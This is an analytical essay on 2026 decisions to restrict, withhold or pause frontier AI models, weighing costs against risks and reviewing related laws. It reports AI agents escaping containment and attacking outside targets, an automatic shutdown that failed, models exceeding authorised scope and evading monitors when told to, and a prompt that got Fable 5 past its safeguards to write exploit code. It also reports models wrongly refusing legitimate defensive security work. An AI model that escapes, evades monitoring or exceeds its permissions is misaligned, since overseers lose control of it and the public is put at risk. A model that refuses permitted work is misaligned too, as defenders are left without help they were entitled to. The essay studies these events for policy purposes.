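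OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on known flaws, but OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because the model had probably learned about some of those flaws in training. Its experts therefore also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory, without giving it any ideas or guidance. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. Its attack on the operating system succeeded within 12 hours.

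An outside test was less conclusive. The security firm Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, and the firm saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Two successes in OpenAI's own laboratory are weak evidence that a model can break into "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI's rating was cautious.

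OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. The rating did not prohibit this, because it describes what a model can do rather than how much risk a release would add. OpenAI may release a Critical model if its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. After a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI's leadership judged that Astra's safeguards met this standard.

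Suppose that an unguarded Astra would cause expected losses of $20 billion a year, and that a safeguarded version would still bring benefits of $5 billion a year. Release is worthwhile only if the safeguards prevent more than three-quarters of the losses. It's hard to tell from OpenAI's tests whether the safeguards meet a standard like this. In a test of attempts to get past cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure could be much lower, because real attempts aren't independent, and separate classifiers and stricter limits on suspicious accounts add protection.

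The evidence on Astra's own behaviour is also mixed. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never tried to. But OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that the absence of failures in its tests doesn't establish reliability, partly because models can recognise tests. OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and can sometimes evade the monitors when told to, so monitoring is less likely to catch any failures that the tests missed. The day after the release, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* (Gooding, 2026) reported that independent testers had seen the model exceed its authorised scope.

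Many of OpenAI's results compare Astra with its predecessor. For example, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often. But a more capable model can do more damage when it fails. If Astra failed half as often but each failure did three times as much damage, the expected harm would be 50% higher.

OpenAI's best argument is that it withheld some of the abilities it had rated. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version could help with defensive tasks such as security code review, but blocked the creation of working attacks. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic and Google also keep their most cyber-capable versions behind separate access tiers. Attackers therefore had no obvious unrestricted substitute from these companies,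 so releasing Astra's full abilities would have added substantial risk. The restricted release was defensible, provided the safeguards work roughly as well against determined attackers as they did in testing.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made a different choice with Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, pulling its planned release in late September after concerns about security, as Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. Whether a restricted release would have been enough depends on the kind of danger. Vetting customers keeps criminals out, but a model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions is dangerous even when its users are honest.

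Shelving the model probably cost the public little, because GPT-6 Astra was already available. Customers lost only the improvement over that version, and only until OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November and released a newer model. If the improvement was worth $2 billion a year, seven weeks without it cost about $0.27 billion. Shelving the model would justify that cost if it lowered the probability of a $100 billion catastrophe by more than 0.27 percentage points.

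The decision is also evidence that security concerns can stop a release at OpenAI. But passing a safety test means less if a developer keeps producing new versions until one passes. If every version has the same hidden flaw and the tests catch it 80% of the time, a single version has a 20% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of five passes is 67%. After a failure, a developer should therefore test the next version with methods it did not use during training, and disclose how many versions failed.

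### What withholding leaves in place

A developer that doubts whether a model is safe to release can keep it for internal use only, but the model can still cause harm. For example, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that an unreleased model played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI learned of it only a week later and has since deactivated the model. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, which suggests that the models it was testing internally had weaker safeguards.

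Internal models may also have access to a company's code, training systems and other AI agents. In an OpenAI test, Astra broke into 10 of 22 pieces of software inspired by those in the company's own systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. OpenAI's containment has other layers besides this kind of software, but the result is a reason to have strong safeguards before staff start using a model. OpenAI's framework required such safeguards for internal use of Astra.

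Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before giving an early version to its staff on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. This was the company's first such review. It was a sensible precaution, but a short review can easily miss rare failures. If a model takes a dangerous action once in 10,000 tasks, there is about a 90% chance that a review of 1,000 tasks will include no such action. Anthropic later reported rare cases of its models taking clearly disallowed actions.

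Withholding a model also doesn't prevent theft. Its weights remain on the company's servers, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's classifiers or monitoring. Tests with safeguards off therefore reflect the danger from theft better than the danger from ordinary customers. If the chance of theft were 5% a year, it would be about 14% over three years. The thief would have a head start over defenders, who would be unprepared because they had never used the model.

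Finally, internal use concentrates power. If only one company has such a model, it could use it to search for flaws in competitors' and governments' software, or to speed up its own research and extend its lead. Outsiders would have little way of knowing. Restricted release reduces this concentration only slightly if most of the partners are large companies.

In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI argues for broad access to defensive tools and expects that advanced cyber abilities won't remain with a few American labs for long. Even if that is right, a short monopoly could matter if the leader used it to build the next model. OpenAI also earns money from broad access, and Forlini reports that it considers defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue.

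A company that withholds a model but uses it heavily itself still exposes the public to the risk that the model will cause an accident or be stolen, while the public gets few of the benefits. If a company can't control a model well enough to release it, the company should also limit which employees and automated systems can use the model, or stop using it.

### Designing a restricted release

A developer that chooses restricted release must decide who gets access. More users can find and repair more flaws, but each is another possible source of leaks or misuse. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations have access to Mythos Preview. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be 53%, compared with 5% for the 11 launch partners alone. Developers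 can limit the damage by monitoring use and withdrawing access.

When fixing flaws takes longer than finding them, the people who can fix them should have priority. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits can pay for AI to write repairs as well as search for flaws, but volunteers who maintain widely used software may need money and staff more than a longer list of flaws. A repair to shared software such as Linux also protects people in countries and organisations without access. Finding flaws in a hospital's own systems, however, requires someone with permission to examine those systems.

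Defenders who don't get access to a model may use another one. After the July attack, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, but the models refused because they misclassified the work as an attack. Forlini reports that Hugging Face then turned to an open Chinese model. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Developers should therefore verify likely defenders before an emergency. Anthropic took a step toward this in October by introducing three tiers of access for security professionals.

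How long the restriction should last depends on repairs, safeguards and what attackers can already use. A fixed end date might arrive before defenders are ready, and a restriction with no end date could last indefinitely, so a developer can combine a review date with conditions for wider access. OpenAI said it would expand access to Astra's advanced functions once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration", a condition too vague for outsiders to check. A developer has little reason to keep restricting defenders if attackers can freely use a comparable model.

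Good conditions would include the share of serious flaws repaired and how successfully outside testers get past the safeguards planned for the next group of users. The number of false alarms also matters. Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If the rate were 5% and one session in 10,000 were malicious, at most one in 500 activations would involve a malicious session. A developer with a better way to identify harmless users could therefore relax the safeguards considerably for them.

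A lack of misuse by the first users is weak evidence that wider access would be safe. If each of 150 organisations had a 1% chance of misusing a model in a year, there would be about a 69% chance of no misuse in the first three months. The developer has also vetted those organisations, so their behaviour is a poor guide to the public's.

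## Deciding whether to pause training, and when to resume

Pausing training can prevent accidents that happen while a company is training and testing a model, which withholding the finished model can't do. Anyone who proposes a pause has to say what would trigger it, what work would stop, how the time would be used, what would end it, and what rivals would do meanwhile. The answers are the inputs to the break-even calculation. The work that stops determines most of the losses from a pause, while the use of the time and the behaviour of rivals determine how far the risk falls.

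### The 2023 letter

About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI developers to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the businessman Elon Musk, but no leading developer paused. The signatories wanted developers and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers wouldn't stop. They were vaguer about when training could resume, requiring only general confidence that more powerful systems would have good effects and manageable risks.

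In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the extra months. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Amodei compares studying them to learn how to align dangerous systems to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are very different, and that researchers can learn a great deal from them about how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise.

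This is a good objection to pausing in 2023 for the sake of alignment research. It is weaker against what the signatories mainly wanted, since people can write safety protocols without a model that can deceive anyone. But Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their safety frameworks later that year without a pause. They did not produce shared rules backed by outside auditors, and it is hard to know whether six months would have been enough to do so.

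If, as Amodei reasons, a pause is useful only once models are capable enough to be worth studying, developers will be pausing when the models can already do damage.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. In early August, the company found evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, at which OpenAI requires safeguards even during development. These two events led to what Fortune (2026) describes as OpenAI's first pause of any development over safety.

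OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but the incident did trigger some of the restrictions. Immediately afterwards, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet.

The pause announced on 18 August was narrow. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It did not announce a halt to pretraining, the earlier, longer stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Much of the other work on Astra stopped until staff could move it to more secure systems, and they moved safety and alignment research first.

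OpenAI spent the two-week pause isolating research systems from the internet, testing their security and extending its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models use tools. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if monitors raise a highest-priority alert about it and they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, so monitoring $10 billion of such work a year would cost about $2 billion. The permanent safeguards could therefore easily cost more than the pause.

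Staff could restart a paused research job once it met the new security requirements, and an outside auditor could check that it did. Before resuming the largest run, OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" from smaller runs, but it didn't say how much.

Rivals did not join the pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one. But *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in July and August and disclosed three incidents in which its models had reached real systems outside an evaluator's badly configured test environment. By September, Amodei was arguing that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. That was a much better response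 than the one in August, because a developer that waits for its own serious incident gives up most of the benefit of learning from someone else's.

OpenAI's second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, an internal research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network's filters and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

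This time OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools, but kept its public products available. It planned to resume after checking its fixes and completing more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI decided not to continue the run in which the model had escaped, and planned a new run with more alignment training.

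A short pause was sensible even though the escape itself did little harm. The failed shutdown was more serious, because early warning is of little use if nobody can act on it, and it was a specific fault that engineers could fix in days. In November, OpenAI reported that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and that frontier training no longer had live internet access. OpenAI might have made some of these improvements without pausing.

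Before the second pause, Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with other developers, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Agreement was difficult, partly because competitors that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's proposals has already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. OpenAI therefore paused alone. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic had paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability after its own incidents, but this was not a joint pause.

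### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time, and wanted the extra weeks mainly to protect its model weights better and improve the model's alignment.

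Delaying a training run before it begins has an advantage over stopping one after an accident, because a model that doesn't exist yet can't escape or have its weights stolen. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay changed anything. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, most of the delay would have happened without a decision to pause.

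*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees off teams that advance its models' abilities and onto work such as alignment. This change is harder to explain as routine scheduling. The company hasn't published a test that the new security and alignment measures must pass before pretraining starts, so nobody outside it can say what would extend the delay beyond the six-week minimum.

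*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also announced an experimental 14-day wait whenever Anthropic finishes training a model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, Anthropic won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Rivals don't have to do the same, but Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days and allowing an agency to extend the wait.

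Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of each measure. The table gives the median estimates from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

| Measure | How much later dangerous abilities would arrive |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
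| 60–90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

The six-week delay in pretraining has such a small effect because staff keep improving their methods with existing models, so the run starts later but goes better. A waiting period, by contrast, applies again to each new model, so it repeatedly slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research. In Lifland's model, each day of waiting postpones the full automation of AI research by roughly a day, whereas each day of a six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous abilities by less than a tenth of a day.

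These estimates are rough. Lifland thinks the figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. Lifland also generously assumes that the 60–90-day wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. A developer could weaken the rule by releasing many modest updates and claiming that none advances the frontier.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland are measuring different things, since six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead and still do very little to postpone danger. The public may also lose very little. If the next model would bring benefits of $20 billion a year, losing six weeks of them would cost $2.3 billion, but losing three days only about $0.16 billion. The few days gained for everyone else hardly matter, so the main reasons to support the delay are the better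 security and alignment. To justify it, these must together reduce the expected loss from theft and model misbehaviour by more than the benefits lost.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei's September essay gives the most detailed argument for these measures. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has improved much faster than before, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI.
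2. In the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.
3. A swarm with greater abilities that was similarly misaligned could cause catastrophic damage.
4. Agents like these might be able to seize control of the whole internet in 6 to 12 months' time, using a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers). The damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars.
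5. With an extra year or two before models become that dangerous, developers could greatly reduce the risk.
6. Developers should therefore slow down.

The incident in the second step actually happened and supports the claim that groups of agents can pursue a goal in ways their developers neither wanted nor noticed in time. Amodei grants that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He also notes that other developers have had similar, less severe incidents, so the cause isn't just one company's carelessness.

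The botnet is an extrapolation. It would happen only if agents became capable enough within the year, stayed about as misaligned as they were in July, and got past their developer's containment and monitoring, and if the people who defend the internet failed to stop them. Only the first condition follows from faster progress. The evidence on misalignment is mixed. Astra never tried to reach forbidden targets in OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face attack, though its predecessor often had, but another OpenAI model escaped less than five weeks after the company announced its stricter controls.

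Amodei says that a swarm "could be" capable of this, but gives no probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the four conditions have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 20% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones hold, and that the disaster would cost $300 billion. The chance of the disaster is then 1.5%, and the expected loss is $4.5 billion. That could justify several weeks of delay, but not a year that costs $20 billion in lost benefits, even if it removed the whole risk. With these numbers, the case for a longer slowdown depends on worse disasters after the botnet, which Amodei thinks are likely to become possible if AI gets more powerful without the necessary guardrails. For someone who thinks all four conditions are nearly certain, the botnet alone could justify the year's delay.

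His forecast is at least easier to check than a forecast of human extinction. It concerns what agents will be able to do by September 2027 at the latest, and evaluators can test much of that on simulated networks without waiting for an attack.

Anyone who finds the September argument convincing should want a much longer delay than anything Anthropic has announced, even though Anthropic describes its measures as first steps and a developer acting alone can't slow the whole field. Amodei says developers could use an extra year or two, but on Lifland's estimates, Anthropic's two measures would postpone the full automation of AI research by less than three weeks, even if every leading developer adopted them. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would provide about two months.

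### Pausing or pacing

Many people in the debate now talk about "pacing" instead of pausing. The word comes from a public letter that Mowshowitz describes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* as a call to prepare to slow down if necessary. For Amodei, pacing means that developers keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. In his November essay, he writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

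Lifland wants developers to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and the US to use the pause to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China's government seems determined to race, Lifland would have US developers resume, but as slowly as they can without losing.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%. If research removes four-fifths of the remaining risk each year, two years will lower it to 0.8%, and Amodei's year or two is enough. If research only halves the risk each year, getting below 1% will take more than four years. If it removes a tenth each year, that will take 29 years. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will require many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary.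 Amodei's confidence that the right choices can make the risks "very small" depends on fast progress in safety research, and he gives little evidence that progress will be that fast.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a similar objection. He agrees that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate for superintelligence. Evidence from current models can't settle whether he is right, because a developer could fix every fault behind the 2026 incidents and still not know how to control a system much more capable than its staff.

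Lifland's plan has its own weak point, which is that the talks could fail. Suppose a six-month pause has a 20% chance of producing an agreement that lowers the risk of catastrophe by 15 percentage points. The expected reduction is 3 points. Without an agreement, the US loses six months of its lead, so the pause is worthwhile only if that loss raises the risk by less than 3.75 points (3 ÷ 0.8). The case for a pause therefore depends as much on whether it would make an agreement more likely as on how dangerous AI is. Lifland expects a pause to show that the US is serious, but a Chinese government might instead see a chance to catch up.

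### Moving limits

Altman and Brockman propose that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and loosen those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. In effect, a developer that reached a limit without them would have to pause until it had them.

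OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Perplexity is easy to measure, and developers can compare scores if they use the same unpublished text and adjust for how each model divides it up. But it is a poor guide to the kind of danger that led OpenAI to pause. Reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model much more capable of attacking a network without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit based on perplexity alone might have allowed all the training that OpenAI stopped in August.

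Altman and Brockman say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a more relevant test, and developers might reach such a limit soon, since OpenAI already finds Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor. But the proposal includes no level for the first limit, no enforcer and no penalty for exceeding it. Without a level, nobody can estimate the limit's costs or benefits. A limit too high for any developer to reach in the next five years would have no effect in that time.

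Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that developers use for AI research. A cap slows progress even if nobody can tell whether a given model is safe, which is an advantage while risk assessment is so poor. But it also slows safe research, unless regulators make exceptions that developers will then try to exploit.

### China and the benefits of speed

Critics of a slowdown argue that it would let China take the lead or would deprive people of large benefits. Amodei accepts much of both arguments. He estimates that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years.

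The argument about China is strong against a long pause by the US alone, because a year's pause would use up the entire US lead if Chinese developers kept their current pace. It is much weaker against Anthropic's six-week pause, because other US developers are still training models and the national lead depends on them too. Better security might even protect that lead, since anyone who stole the weights of the best US model could eliminate it immediately. Mowshowitz also agrees with Amodei that the US has other ways to slow China down and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

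Critics who oppose a pause because China might take the lead have to show that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than whatever the US would build in a hurry if it didn't pause. That depends partly on politics and partly on how careful Chinese developers are. If a misaligned superintelligence would be equally disastrous whoever built it, being first is valuable only to a country that would use its lead to make the system safer.

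The benefits lost by pausing depend on how soon they would otherwise arrive. If advanced AI would prevent a third of the world's 170,000 deaths a day, delaying it by a year would mean about 21 million more deaths. If every life counts equally, the delay would be worthwhile provided it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.26 percentage points.

For someone who thinks the risk is 10%, a year of safety research would have to remove only about a fortieth of it to justify the delay. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and at that level the research would have to remove more than two-thirds, which is very unlikely. The benefits of speed are therefore a good argument against a year's pause only for people who think the risk is low. A delay of a few days or weeks is easier for both groups to justify because it needs a much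 smaller reduction in risk, as long as there is a specific reason to expect that reduction.

### What should end a pause

The pauses of 2026 ended, or will end, either on a set date or when the developer is satisfied. A date is easy to check, but it arrives whether or not anyone has made the system safer. Anthropic's 14-day wait will expire even if researchers spend the two weeks finding problems, unless the company extends it. If only the developer's confidence can end a pause, it could last indefinitely, or end as soon as the developer feels pressure from competitors.

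A better condition for resuming training would require a specific result. After an escape, for example, the fix could have to survive attacks by testers who did not design it. Even a good result would leave considerable uncertainty. If testers make 10,000 attempts and none succeeds, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 0.03%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a training run with a million tasks of the same kind could produce about 300 escapes.

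Developers therefore can't rely on testing to rule out escapes, and should also require proof that they can stop a run when one happens. Given its failed shutdown, OpenAI could test this before resuming by triggering false alarms when its operators don't expect them and measuring how often, and how fast, the runs stop. The 35 seconds OpenAI reports is reassuring only if the order to halt reliably gets through.

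Work can resume in stages. In August, OpenAI decided to move safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. This was a good decision, because a complete stop would also have halted the research that the pause was meant to make time for. But this research often uses the same dangerous models, so it needs the same protection.

OpenAI was also right not to continue the run in which its model had escaped. The company was already penalising such behaviour during training, according to 北京商报, but the model escaped anyway. Closing the gap in the network would not have changed what the model had learned. A developer that pauses training after a model misbehaves should have to justify continuing from that model instead of returning to an earlier version or starting a new run.

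Someone also has to decide whether the condition for resuming has been met, and the developer loses revenue every week its leaders wait. Outside evaluators working inside the company, as Amodei proposes, could see the test results and report whether those support resuming. They would be most useful if the developer wrote down the required results before the pause began. In August, OpenAI set no final date for its largest run, which was reasonable while it was still gathering evidence. But a developer may never get the evidence it wants, so it should also say beforehand whether it would then redesign the model, ask outsiders to review the standard or abandon the run.

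## When a government makes the decision

A government can bind every company in its territory, so it can act on the combined risk from all their models. It can also impose restrictions that a developer would never adopt voluntarily.

Governments also have duties that companies don't. Anthropic did not have to explain to anyone why it held back Mythos Preview. An agency usually needs a statute that authorises its decision, must give reasons for it, and may have to defend those reasons in court.

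The agency often knows less about the model than the developer, although it may know more about foreign attackers. Suppose one in 20 frontier releases is dangerous, and an agency's tests give the right answer 80% of the time. Out of 100 releases, the agency would block four of the five dangerous ones and 19 of the 95 safe ones, so about five in every six blocked models would be safe. Blocking a safe model does much less damage if the block lasts two weeks and the developer can appeal than if it lasts indefinitely.

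### What the laws count as catastrophic

The table compares three laws with a fourth, SB 1047, that California's governor vetoed.

| Law | Harm it covers | Main duty | Can the state block a release? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents | No | In force since January 2026 |
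| New York's RAISE Act | Close to California's, after amendment | Similar, with faster incident reports | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk", with no figure for deaths or damage | Assess and reduce the risk, secure the model, report serious incidents | Yes, by requiring restriction, withdrawal or recall | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
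| California's SB 1047 | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of such harm | Yes, through the courts | Vetoed in September 2024 |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also counts a harm only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The threshold of 50 people is far below the thousands in OpenAI's framework. The lower threshold is reasonable because the law mainly requires disclosure, which burdens developers less than withholding a model. The single-incident rule is a weakness, since 500 separate cyberattacks costing $10 million each would do $5 billion of damage without meeting the definition.

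New York's legislature originally passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that removed this ban.

The EU's definition is broader. It covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The law presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A definition with no minimum number of deaths lets regulators respond to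 harms that nobody predicted, but it gives developers less warning of which risks will count.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, is more specific. It names four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories promise to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves. Developers don't need the European Commission's permission to release a model, but the Commission can require them to reduce the risk if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn, and fine a company that refuses.

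### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 would have made California the first US state able to stop a release because the model might cause a catastrophe. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down promptly. Supporters, including Yoshua Bengio, argued that the state should not wait for proof of catastrophic harm, because only a catastrophe could provide it.

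Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, which could create a "false sense of security" about smaller, specialised ones. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings. He wanted rules based on empirical evidence but did not want to wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Newsom had a point about the evidence, which in 2024 consisted mostly of forecasts. But developers hold much of the evidence about what their models can do, so a state that waits for it without requiring disclosure may wait a long time. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, partly solves this problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends transparency as the right first step. He thinks laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the main risks.

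When OpenAI's model escaped in September 2026, the automatic shutdown failed. SB 1047's shutdown requirement was meant to prevent this kind of fault, so the failure supports that part of the vetoed bill. A legal duty would have given OpenAI another reason to test the shutdown, though it wouldn't have guaranteed that it worked.

### Voluntary access before release

No federal statute in the US defines an AI catastrophe or requires approval for a new model. In May 2026 the White House planned a signing ceremony for an order on reviewing frontier models before release, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand. Lawfare reports that President Trump feared the order would get in the way of the US lead over China. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement.

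On 2 June, Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. The order explicitly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

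An essay in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration couldn't have imposed licensing without a statute and that the courts would quickly block any attempt. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department invoked a statute as its authority.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States, and this included Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

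According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, but the legal grounds for the directive give some idea of it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and on rules against diverting goods to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

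The law firm considers both the order's target and its reach new. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the position that export controls didn't cover remote access to software, and Congress was considering a bill to give it the power to control such access. Fear of Chinese or Russian intelligence services also doesn't obviously justify cutting off a customer in Canada.

The government published no evidence. Most public information comes from Anthropic, which had received only a verbal account from officials when it complied. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same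 flaws. All eight models it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

If this is right, what the researchers obtained from Fable 5 added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. But Anthropic had a large commercial interest in that conclusion, and its comparison covers only the results in Amazon's report. A determined attacker might have got more from the same technique.

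Anthropic also objected that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier releases, because every developer's safeguards have similar narrow weaknesses. This is a good objection because, if every frontier model has some narrow bypass, finding one in Fable 5 is not evidence that it is more dangerous than the models that stayed on sale. The government needed evidence that this bypass exposed something worse than the bypasses in other models did.

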